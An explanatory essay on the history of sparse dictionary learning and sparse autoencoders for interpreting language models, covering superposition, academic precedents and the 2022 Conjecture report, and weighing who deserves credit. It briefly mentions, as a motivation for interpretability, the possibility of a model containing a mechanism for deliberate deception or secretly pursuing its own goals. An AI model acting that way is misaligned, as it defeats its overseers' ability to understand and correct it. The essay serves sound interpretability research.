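# Sparse dictionary learning on language models before Anthropic scaled it: the work, the parallel discovery and the credit

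## What sparse dictionary learning does to a language model's activations

Sparse dictionary learning takes a large collection of vectors (lists of numbers) and finds a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Two vision researchers introduced it in the 1990s to explain how the brain might encode images. Other researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks, hoping that people will be able to say what each direction means.

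Academic groups tried sparse dictionary learning on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words, and by 2021 on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2022 and 2023, independent AI safety researchers and Anthropic turned to the sparse autoencoder, an approximation that takes less computation. Anthropic scaled it up in 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in commercial use. Who deserves credit depends on what each group added, which is hard to judge without knowing how the method works.

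### Activations and neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. Each block of computation in turn reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. Attention blocks carry information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. An activation is the vector at one point in the network for one token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small transformer with 128 numbers per token in its residual stream and 512 in its single MLP layer.

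Those 512 numbers are the layer's neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the word suits the MLP layer better than the residual stream. If you rotate a vector like the residual stream in any way, and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, the network behaves exactly as before. Every individual number has changed, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to mean something. This doesn't work in the MLP layer, because the simple function acts on each number separately. In the simplest case this function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Acting on each number separately makes training somewhat more likely to line meanings up with neurons.

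A network's neurons often do not match up one-to-one with its features, the properties it represents. One neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Someone who sees one fire cannot tell which of its meanings is present, and the weight connecting it to another neuron is just as ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues also saw this as a safety problem. They wanted a complete list of a network's features because it would help show that the network contains no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. A list of neurons cannot serve that purpose if each neuron has several unrelated meanings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes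 polysemanticity as a pervasive challenge in state-of-the-art models.

### Superposition, and three ways of dealing with it

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in September 2022, develops one explanation for why a network would mix its features like this. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Two mathematical results make this plausible. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Compressed sensing theory also shows that one can often recover a long vector with mostly zero entries from a much shorter summary of it.

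Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. If every feature is rare, though, neighbours seldom occur together and the interference does little harm.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on tiny networks with artificial data whose features they had chosen. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always present, it learned to represent only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions, but this one did because the ReLU at its output could filter out small amounts of interference. The experiment proves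 that superposition can happen. That it happens in real language models is inferred from how common polysemantic neurons are, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of their toy results would generalise.

The rest of this explanation uses a smaller case that is easier to draw, in which three equally important, equally rare features share two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart. We can write these as d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate, which plays the role of a single neuron, is 1 when the first feature is present and −0.5 when either of the others is. All three features therefore change it, and reading one axis at a time blurs them even though their directions are distinct. *From Approximation to Emergence*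 (2026) gives the general reason, which is that the architecture fixes the coordinate axes, training fixes the feature directions, and nothing forces the two to align.

*Toy Models* lists three remedies for superposition. One is to build models without it. This was easy in the toy networks, where a penalty on the hidden activations during training was enough, though it raised the error. For real models, the authors expected a large drop in performance, because superposition lets a network act as if it had more neurons than it does. They thought that designs which run only part of the network on each token might reduce that drop.

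The opposite remedy, dictionary learning, leaves the model as it is and searches for the overlapping directions afterwards. It cannot harm the model, but the researcher no longer knows how many features to look for, and the computation is enormous. Elhage and colleagues imagined having to break down a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. They called this a major engineering challenge, unlike the ones AI laboratories were set up for. They also suggested combining the two approaches by training a model with somewhat less superposition, so that the search afterwards becomes easier. They did not say which of the three they preferred, and thought all three looked very difficult for a serious language model.

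### The dictionary learning problem

Write x for an activation. Dictionary learning looks for directions d₁, d₂, … dₙ, each of length one, and for coefficients a₁, a₂, … aₙ such that

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, with only a few of the aᵢ different from zero.

All activations share the same directions, but each has its own coefficients, which give the strength of each feature on that token. In the work on sparse autoencoders, the coefficients are zero or positive. Sparse dictionary learning finds both the directions and the coefficients from a large set of activations alone.

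The problem comes from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field, psychologists then at Cornell University, described it in 1996 in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to structure at one place, orientation and scale. They showed that a code for natural images in which few units are active at a time can account for these properties. A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, focused particularly on overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has dimensions. Superposition would create the same situation in a language model.

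It is also the case in which sparsity makes a difference. In the triangle example, suppose the activation is x = (2, 0). Twice the first direction gives x, but so does three times the first plus one of each of the others, because the second and third directions add up to (−1, 0). The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients doesn't change the result. There are therefore infinitely many exact answers, and we can't choose between them from the activation alone.

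A rule that prefers fewer active directions can choose among the exact answers. The most literal version would penalise the number of nonzero coefficients. However, that number jumps from one whole number to the next, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the usual training methods therefore cannot optimise it directly, because they need a smooth slope to follow. The common substitute is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' sizes. That sum is 2 for the coefficients (2, 0, 0) and 5 for (3, 1, 1). It is also more than 2 for every other exact answer with no negative coefficients, so the sparse answer has the lowest penalty. Olshausen and Field's original penalty used a slightly different formula, which *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, calls a close cousin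 of L1.

### Solving by iteration, or in one pass

The textbook procedure alternates between solving for the coefficients with the directions fixed and improving the directions with the coefficients fixed. Solving for the coefficients takes more computation, because it requires a separate optimisation for every activation.

A standard algorithm for finding the coefficients is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts with a guess, measures how far the resulting sum is from x, and adjusts every coefficient in the direction that reduces the error. In the version for coefficients that cannot be negative, it then subtracts a small fixed amount from each one and sets any negative results to zero. It repeats these steps, using the change between the last two rounds to take a longer step. Over the rounds, the coefficients of weak candidates fall to zero and those of useful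 ones settle. This repetition adds little computing time for a few thousand image patches, but a lot for billions of activations.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the whole loop with one learned step. It is a small neural network with a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation it receives. Its first half, the encoder, computes the coefficients:

a = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix with one row for each dictionary direction, and b is a list of offsets, which can set the level a feature has to reach before it counts. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

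x̂ = Da + b′

The columns of D are the directions d₁ to dₙ, so this is the weighted sum from before, plus a constant vector b′. (Some versions leave the constant out.) Training adjusts all of these numbers together, over a great many activations, to make the following loss small:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, and the researcher sets λ to control how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The columns of D must also keep length one. Otherwise training could shrink every coefficient and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the coefficients any sparser.

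In the triangle example, a single pass can find the sparse solution without iteration. If the rows of E are the three directions and the offsets are zero, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1 for x = (2, 0). The ReLU then turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which is the sparse solution.

It also shows where a single pass fails. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, then x = d₁ + d₂, and the same encoder returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the right features at half their strength. Better weights cannot fix this in general. To read the first coefficient correctly in every mixture of two features, the first row of E would have to be at right angles to both d₂ and d₃. In a plane, only the zero vector meets that condition, and it detects nothing. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove more generally that when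 two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, an encoder of this form must fall short of the best sparse solution, even where compressed sensing guarantees that the solution can be found.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, O'Neill and colleagues found that per-input optimisation recovered the true coefficients with a correlation more than 10% higher than a sparse autoencoder's. They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 directions on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and had a language model describe each feature and predict where it would activate. Per-input optimisation and the sparse autoencoder both had median scores near 0.6 out of 1, while a one-pass encoder with an extra hidden layer scored 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues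 acknowledge that they had not tuned per-input optimisation for this task, so its tie with the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods before choosing the sparse autoencoder. They needed a method that could handle 8 billion activations, and they worried that iterative solvers might be too strong. Such a solver could recover features that the language model itself cannot use and that therefore play no part in its computation. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have a similar ability to extract features. O'Neill and colleagues consider limiting the encoder in this way excessive, because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of computation, which a single simple layer matches poorly. The scale argument does not depend on this dispute, and it was probably sufficient for anyone working with billions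 of activations in 2023.

The autoencoder was not new either. *Representation Learning* already treated sparse autoencoders as an established family in 2012. It remarked that few papers on them used the L1 penalty, although that penalty's role in sparse coding made it the natural choice.

### What the penalty does to the coefficients

As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients. In the earlier example, x = (2, 0), the correct coefficient for the first direction is 2. If λ is 1 and the other two coefficients are zero, the loss is (a − 2)² + a, where a is the first direction's coefficient. At a = 2 the reconstruction is perfect, and the loss of 2 comes entirely from the penalty. The loss is lowest at a = 1.5, where its slope, 2(a − 2) + 1, is zero. There the squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.5, for a total of 1.75. Training therefore identifies the right direction but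 underestimates its strength by a quarter.

This is shrinkage, also known as feature suppression. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from the winter 2023–24 round of a training programme for alignment researchers, derives the rule. For a loss of this form, a feature of true strength g comes out at g − λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 comes out at zero. Because the same amount is subtracted from every feature, weak features lose a larger share of their strength. Statisticians had long known the effect from Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty, and the first "s" in its name stands for "shrinkage". Taking a single pass does not cause the effect, since FISTA minimises the same loss and also arrives at 1.5.

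The post measured this shrinkage in autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. Retraining only the decoder, without the penalty, removed about 9% of the squared error and 24% of the damage to the language model's predictions caused by replacing the real activations with reconstructions. How much a feature shrank depended considerably on its frequency, although the simple formula implies that frequency should make no difference.

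*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a cleaner test, which keeps the autoencoder's choice of active directions and refits only their strengths. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, closing 91% of the reconstruction gap. The same refitting produced no systematic change in an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and has no L1 term. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had earlier split the encoder into a part that selects the active features and a part that estimates their strengths, and applied the penalty only to the first. Their version needed about half as many active features for a reconstruction of similar quality. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists other fixes, including learned thresholds. All of this work came after the 2022 and 2023 autoencoders at issue in the credit question, which used the plain L1 penalty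 and did not correct the shrinkage.

By September 2022, the mathematical problem was 26 years old, sparse autoencoders were familiar, and *Toy Models* had listed dictionary learning as one of three options for language models. There are four answers to who deserves the credit for what followed. One is that academics came first, because they had already applied dictionary learning to word embeddings and to a transformer. Another is that the independent researchers deserve the main credit, because their December 2022 report led to the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. A third is that Anthropic was getting there in parallel through its own experiments. Finally, some would say that who came first hardly matters, because the important step was scaling the method to a production model.

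## The case that academic researchers had done it first

The argument for the academics starts with their earlier publication dates. In 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University rebuilt word embeddings from sparse combinations of learned directions. By the spring of 2021, a group from Facebook and the University of California, Berkeley had done the same with the activations of a transformer. Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022, and the independent safety researchers reported their first results with sparse autoencoders three months later. Bruno Olshausen, who had introduced sparse coding with David Field in 1996, also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

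### Word embeddings, 2015 to 2019

Embedding methods such as word2vec and GloVe give every word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, but the individual numbers in a vector rarely have a meaning that a person could name.

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues learned a dictionary for each of four sets of ready-made word vectors, using an L1 penalty. GloVe vectors of 300 numbers became vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91% of them zero. Across seven benchmark tasks, such as sentiment classification, the sparse vectors scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the originals.

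They also tested whether people could make sense of the new dimensions. A judge saw five words, four of which ranked highest on one dimension, and had to pick out the fifth. In one example, the intruder was "identity" and the other words were "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three judges averaged 57% on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones, with 100 items for each.

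In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors those meanings would have had as separate words. "Tie", for example, can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. Under a simplified model of how people produce text, they proved that each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that meaning. To check this, they merged pairs of words into artificial ambiguous ones and retrained the embedding. The predicted and actual vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with ten merged pairs and above 0.7 with 30,000, where 1 means the same direction.

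As in the triangle example, the sum alone does not determine its parts. Arora and colleagues therefore searched for about 2,000 directions that the whole vocabulary could share, and let each word use only a few. They called these directions atoms of discourse. Sharing helps identify the parts. For example, the garment meaning of "tie" should use the same direction as "shoe" and "jacket".

Subramanian and colleagues (2017) then trained a sparse autoencoder on GloVe and word2vec vectors in *SPINE*, five years before the independent safety researchers trained theirs. Their loss, set out in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020), combines the reconstruction error with two terms that encourage sparsity and interpretability, instead of using the plain L1 penalty. In a large crowdsourced version of the intruder test, people found the resulting dimensions easier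 to interpret than those from existing methods.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, went back to sparse coding, with non-negative coefficients. They found directions with clear meanings, which they called word factors, and used them to improve results on word analogy tasks by a large margin. They also suggested comparing the factors of embeddings trained on different texts to find biases in those texts.

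The fifth precedent, Word2Sense by Panigrahi and colleagues (2019), is weaker because they built a new interpretable embedding rather than taking apart vectors that a neural network had already learned. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model designed to find topics in documents. *Word Equations* (2020) describes Word2Sense as a generative approach in which every dimension is a sense and every word is a sparse probability distribution over senses.

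Some of this work went beyond single words. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) applied sparse coding to the vectors of a simple sentence autoencoder. It reports that Goh had done the same in 2016 with the internal vectors of an image-captioning system and of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data.

This work is good precedent for the mathematics but weaker precedent for interpreting language models, because a word embedding is a lookup table. "Tie" has the same vector in every sentence, and there are no later layers whose behaviour the directions could help explain.

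### A transformer in 2021

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned to word vectors that depend on context. Chen and Olshausen had both worked on the 2019 word factors, which split the vector for "apple" into 0.16 of a fruit factor, 0.22 of a factor for mobile phones and IT, smaller amounts of "dessert" and "organism", and a remainder. The 2021 paper hypothesized that a transformer's vector for a word in a particular sentence would decompose in the same way.

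Most interpretability work on transformers at the time used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a known property, such as part of speech, from the activations. A probe can only confirm structure that the researcher already had in mind, and Yun and colleagues offered dictionary learning as a way around this limit. Bricken and colleagues made much the same case for it in 2023, contrasting it with methods that look for what researchers already expect.

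Yun and colleagues used a version of BERT, an older Google language model, that has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. They pooled the output vectors of different layers and learned a single dictionary from them. They shared the dictionary across layers because a direction that an early layer adds to the residual stream should still be present in later layers, and a shared dictionary makes it possible to follow that direction through the network.

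Training used the standard method of alternating between finding coefficients and updating the directions. FISTA found non-negative coefficients for 200 vectors at a time, and each update of the directions gave less weight to frequent words so that "the" and "a" would not dominate. The coefficients minimised the same loss as in a plain sparse autoencoder, apart from a factor of one half on the error. Training ran for 200,000 rounds, took about two days on one consumer graphics card, and processed at most 40 million vectors. Bricken and colleagues later used 200 times as many.

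Yun and colleagues plotted an importance curve for each direction, or transformer factor, to see where it emerges. Each point on the curve is the average of the factor's 1,000 largest coefficients at that layer. Factors that peak in the early layers and then slowly decline usually stand for one meaning of one word, while those that peak after layer 6 stand for patterns across a phrase or a longer passage. The curves are fairly smooth, whereas the same plot for BERT's raw coordinates shows no particular pattern. The researchers separated phrase patterns from longer-range ones by hand because the curves cannot distinguish them.

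Factor 30 is Yun and colleagues' best-measured example. At the input, its strongest activations are on the word "left" in several senses. By layer 4, they are all on "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". The researchers checked this on the Brown corpus, which is hand-labeled with parts of speech. They fitted a simple classifier that used only the factor's layer 4 activation to decide whether "left" was a verb. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5. A BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger scored 94.1.

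The comparison favors the factor a little, because Yun and colleagues picked it for seeming to track this distinction and fitted the classifier to this one question, while the other two systems label every kind of word. A lead of 0.2 points on a single word also means little. But Yun and colleagues trained the dictionary without any part-of-speech labels, and one number from it separated the verb from the other uses almost perfectly. That is strong evidence that the method can find a real property of the text.

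For ten of the phrase-level factors, Yun and colleagues inspected the 200 strongest activations at each of four layers and counted how many matched a description of the factor. One factor responds to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 activations matched at layer 4 or layer 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Probably nobody would have trained a probe for this pattern. The patterns over longer passages included repeated text and the opening of a biography.

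Yun and colleagues also varied the input by hand. Factor 35, which they describe as detecting consecutive adjectives, had an activation of 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". Other enthusiastic adjectives gave 9.2, negative ones gave 8.2, and an unrelated sentence gave zero. They took this as confirmation of their description. But neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") gave only 6.2, while deleting three of the original adjectives to leave "thrilling and sometimes downright silly" gave 7.8. If the factor detected only runs of adjectives, the longer neutral run should have scored higher, so it seems to respond at least partly to words that express opinion.

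### Was the dictionary overcomplete?

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this work in a single sentence, describing the result as an "undercomplete" basis of features, meaning one with fewer directions than dimensions. The word matters for credit because elsewhere in the paper they argue that having more directions than dimensions makes their problem very different from earlier attempts at sparse decomposition. If Yun and colleagues had an undercomplete dictionary, they were solving an easier problem.

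The 2021 paper does not support the description. Yun and colleagues write that the number of directions is "typically" greater than the number of dimensions, which makes the representation overcomplete. Their appendix on training gives the vector size (768), penalty strength, batch size and training time, but not the dictionary size. The highest-numbered factor in the paper is 322, which gives only a minimum for the dictionary size. By the standard definition, "overcomplete" is therefore the better-supported description of the method, although "typically" leaves open whether the particular dictionary they trained was overcomplete.

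"Undercomplete" could fit in a looser sense. One dictionary covered many layers, and some factors are active mainly in early layers and others mainly in late ones. Even with more than 768 directions in total, the dictionary might have had fewer than 768 for any one layer. Bricken and colleagues do not give this or any other reason for using the term.

### What the academic papers lacked

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues set three standards for a useful decomposition. People should be able to describe when each feature is active and what changing it does to the rest of the network. The features together should also account for a significant part of what the layer does, which one can measure by the effect on the model's predictions.

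Yun and colleagues tested what causes a factor to activate, but not how the model uses it. They changed the input text, using both the hand-made sentences and LIME, a technique that masks random words and estimates how much each one contributes to a factor's activation. They did not strengthen or remove a factor inside BERT to see whether the model's output changed, so the factor for "left" could be a pattern that BERT computes but never uses. They also did not replace BERT's activations with the reconstructions to measure how much the dictionary had missed. These are serious omissions if the goal is to explain how a model works, but Yun and colleagues presented their method as a visualisation tool.

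Yun and colleagues also had no interpretability score for a large sample of factors. The embedding researchers had been more careful. Faruqui and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues had both tested how well people understood many of their dimensions. Yun and colleagues built a public website so readers could look beyond the selected examples, citing the risk of cherry-picking. Their appendix shows why a score was needed. It labels factor 24 "male name", yet the 15 passages it prints for that factor include one about a mushroom, *Mutinus elegans*, and another about a dinosaur. In the workshop version, they also concede that the factor for "light" as a noun is an exception, since one of its top examples is a "light brown" car.

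The link to superposition is harder to judge because Arora and colleagues and Yun and colleagues both used that word. They meant that a vector is a sum of meaningful parts, whereas Elhage and colleagues later used it for their hypothesis that networks overlap features for lack of dimensions. In Arora and colleagues' theorem, meanings mix because a word such as "tie" has only one vector, which averages over all the contexts in which the word appears. This would happen however many dimensions were available. So the academics had the decomposition and, for word embeddings, a theory of it, but they had not connected it to polysemantic neurons or to a shortage of dimensions. That connection made the decomposition look to safety researchers like a possible route to a complete list of a model's features.

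### Influence and neglect

The academic researchers built on one another's work. Arora and colleagues name the sparse coding of Faruqui and colleagues as an inspiration, and Yun and colleagues start from the results of Arora's and Zhang's groups. This line of work has also continued without autoencoders. *DB-KSVD* (2025) adapts a classic alternating algorithm to large sets of transformer embeddings, including image embeddings. Since iterative methods are still being developed, Yun and colleagues' use of an iterative solver is a poor reason to discount their priority.

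There is much less evidence that the safety researchers learned the method from these papers. Bricken and colleagues cite all five embedding papers and Yun's, write that their work builds on a longer tradition, and thank Olshausen for comments. But when they explain why they chose a sparse autoencoder, they name the independent report of December 2022 as the precedent, and they mention *SPINE* only under related work. Citations and comments on a nearly finished paper show that Anthropic knew of the academic work by October 2023, but not that this work prompted the project.

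At least one person, the blogger credwood, started directly from the 2021 paper. In *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, credwood adapted Yun's published code to GPT-type models when Anthropic had released results only on toy models. Credwood called the 2021 paper the most promising work so far in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks' internal computations, but didn't produce a new dictionary because even the two-day training run required more computing power than credwood had.

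Few others followed up on Yun's paper, even though Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in AI, was a coauthor and Synced (2021), an AI news site, covered it in April 2021. A likelier explanation than obscurity is that academic language researchers and AI safety researchers had formed separate communities. Some of the academic work met the technical definition of mechanistic interpretability but was not called that. By 2023, people within AI safety were complaining that their colleagues dismissed the large academic literature on interpretability. Critics also accused safety researchers of cherry-picking results, a weakness that Yun's paper shares.

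Academic and safety researchers who work on interpretability both want explanations that people can understand, and in this case both wanted to break the same kind of vector into the same kind of parts. This weakens the defence that academics mostly study other problems, on other kinds of systems, so their results seldom help with safety. That defence is plausible for a topic such as whether a capable model might secretly pursue its own goals. A safety researcher who had read Yun and colleagues in 2021 would have found a working method, with code, more than a year before *Toy Models* called dictionary learning a major engineering challenge.

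The later work did not repeat the academic papers, though the complaint that they were neglected is fair. Subramanian and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder on fixed word vectors, and Yun and colleagues had used an iterative solver on a transformer. None of these papers applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer, which is what the independent researchers tried in 2022.

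## The independent report of December 2022 and its artificial data

The case for crediting the independent researchers is that they opened the way to language models by showing publicly that a very simple autoencoder was enough. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from directions they had chosen, trained a sparse autoencoder on them, and found that it recovered those directions almost completely. They could check this result because they knew the true features, which were not known for the word vectors in *SPINE*.

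The three, who were independent of Anthropic and of the universities, worked for Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety start-up in London that had raised about $10 million, mainly from commercial investors. In a retrospective on its first eight months, published on 23 November, Conjecture (2022) judged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It regretted the months spent polishing an earlier paper on polysemanticity and promised to publish faster, even if the results were imperfect and "sometimes even stupid". Its staff had also become convinced, after talking to other interpretability researchers, that a lot of useful knowledge came from short experiments nobody had written up.

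The autoencoder report came out about three weeks later. Its authors called the results preliminary and incomplete, left out their code to save time, and wrote that they were sharing early so others could start extracting features as soon as possible.

### Building activations from known features

Sharkey and colleagues drew 512 random vectors of length one in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features. To make each artificial activation, they picked five features on average, multiplied each by a random number between 0 and 1, and added the results.

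They wanted some features to be more common than others and some to occur together, as they expected of features in real text. So they drew a sample from 512 normally distributed variables with random correlations, and replaced each number with the fraction of the normal distribution below it. They then lowered these values exponentially along the list, so that early features were more frequent than late ones, and rescaled them to keep the average number of active features at five. Each feature's final value was its probability of being active.

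A reader of the report pointed out that this procedure correlates the features' probabilities but not their appearances. Once the probabilities are set, the features appear independently, like coins with related biases tossed separately. Features that occur together are harder to separate, because an autoencoder with too few directions can merge them to save one. The artificial data may therefore have been an easier test than the authors intended.

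The autoencoder was the plain one-pass kind, but its loss differed from the standard one in a detail that later caused trouble:

loss = |x − x̂|²/256 + α(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/n

The squared error is an average over the 256 dimensions, and the L1 penalty is an average over the n directions in the dictionary. The penalty coefficient α plays the same role as λ.

Sharkey and colleagues scored the result with the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature, they found the closest learned direction and took the cosine similarity between the two. The MMCS is the average of these values over all the true features, and a perfect dictionary scores 1. In the triangle example, suppose a dictionary with only two directions has learned d₁ exactly and merged d₂ and d₃ into the direction halfway between them, (−1, 0). The first feature scores 1 and the other two score 0.5 each, so the MMCS is 0.67.

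The order of the learned directions does not affect this score. Surplus directions do not affect it either, so a dictionary full of duplicates or meaningless extras can still score 1. The authors acknowledged the problem with duplicates and planned to look for a better measure.

### What the autoencoder recovered

With a dictionary of exactly the right size, recovery was good for any α from about 0.03 to 0.3.

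Good recovery here means finding the right directions. The strengths could still be wrong, and MMCS cannot detect this because it compares only directions. For a dictionary of size 512, this loss function is equivalent to the standard one with λ equal to half of α. By the shrinkage rule, a feature of strength 0.5 appearing alone would lose about 1.5% of its strength at the bottom of the workable range and 15% at the top.

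Dictionary size mattered even less. Recovery was nearly complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size, and declined only slowly beyond that. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a real model has. A researcher could choose a dictionary that was probably too large, and the only drawback would be extra computing time.

Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties, and the authors concluded that the two settings have to be searched for together. Much of this interaction probably arose because their loss divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary. If the same five features are active, their coefficients add up to the same total in a dictionary of 4,096 directions as in one of 512. The division makes the penalty eight times smaller in the larger dictionary, so α has to be eight times larger to have the same effect. One reader suspected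 something like this because the pattern was so regular. Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly" because it had made good settings harder to find, and recalled that Logan Smith had identified the problem during a follow-up project.

The authors were slightly surprised that the method worked at all. An autoencoder is trained to minimise its loss, and it might have reached a low loss with the wrong directions. When the penalty was too low, it did reconstruct the data accurately using directions that did not match the true features. But the report mentions two reasons that already existed to expect success at the right setting: a textbook proof about recovering combinations of features by L1 minimisation, and a 2022 study by Whittington and colleagues showing that autoencoders recover true features under certain constraints, including sparsity and non-negative coefficients. The main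 result was therefore more a practical demonstration than a mathematical discovery, intended for people who had just read *Toy Models* and were wondering which algorithm to try.

An appendix reports an alternative method, adding noise to the autoencoder's input. This also led the autoencoder to the true features, but usually a little less accurately, and the amount of noise had to be within a narrower range. The authors left noise out of their other experiments to have one fewer setting to search for.

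### Choosing settings without knowing the truth

Nobody can compute the MMCS with the true features of a real language model, so Sharkey and colleagues needed other ways to tell whether a penalty and a dictionary size were right. They found three signs that went with good recovery on artificial data, then looked for the same signs in a six-layer, 31-million-parameter transformer they had trained on Wikipedia text. Its residual stream had 256 dimensions and each MLP layer had 1,024 neurons. They applied the autoencoders to the MLP activations and presented the second layer as roughly representative.

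On artificial data, dead directions were one sign that the dictionary or the penalty was too large. This makes sense, because a spare direction has nothing left to explain and the penalty pushes it towards zero. Directions almost never died while the dictionary was no larger than the true number of features. The largest dictionary with no dead directions was exactly the right size, and the highest penalty at which it had none was an α of 0.177, well inside the workable range. In the language model, however, no directions died even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400.

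Another sign, which they called loss stickiness, was a flat stretch in the loss. As the penalty rises, the reconstruction error stays nearly constant for a while and then jumps. The L1 term also levels off before it collapses to zero. On artificial data, recovery was good where both were flat, presumably because once an autoencoder has found the true features, a slightly higher penalty does not make another solution better. The results on the language model were much harder to interpret. The loss fell sharply at around 1,024 directions and was flat around 32,000, but it had no clear peak to mark the right size. The fall at 1,024 may not be evidence about features, since a dictionary with fewer directions than the layer has neurons cannot cover the whole space.

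The last method was to compare dictionaries of different sizes, using the MMCS between a smaller and a larger one. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features must agree, while two wrong ones will probably differ from each other. The authors reported that agreement peaked at the right settings on artificial data, but a reader thought the plot's highest value belonged to a dictionary half the true size. A small dictionary that learns the most common features exactly, without blending several into one, will also agree with larger dictionaries, so this method cannot show that it is too small.

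In the language model, the average agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. By a rough calculation, random directions in 1,024 dimensions would score about 0.14 even with 102,400 candidates to match, so the dictionaries had something in common. But with an average of 0.4, most features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in another.

### The figure of 100,000 features

The report's best-known number is its estimate that the model has more than 100,000 features, or 400 for every dimension of its residual stream. The estimate is based on finding no dead directions in a dictionary of 102,400, and it assumes that directions start to die once a dictionary has more of them than the model has features. The authors told readers to take this with "a very heavy pinch of salt" and suggested that noise in the data could also be keeping the directions alive.

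They still worried about how much compute the method would need. The largest autoencoder would have had about 210 million weights, nearly seven times as many as the whole language model it was meant to explain. If the ratio of features to dimensions was right, or grew in bigger models, extracting the features of the largest models might take more compute than training them. Safety researchers would also want to repeat the extraction many times during training. The report therefore ends with some doubt about its method and describes building models without superposition as an increasingly attractive idea.

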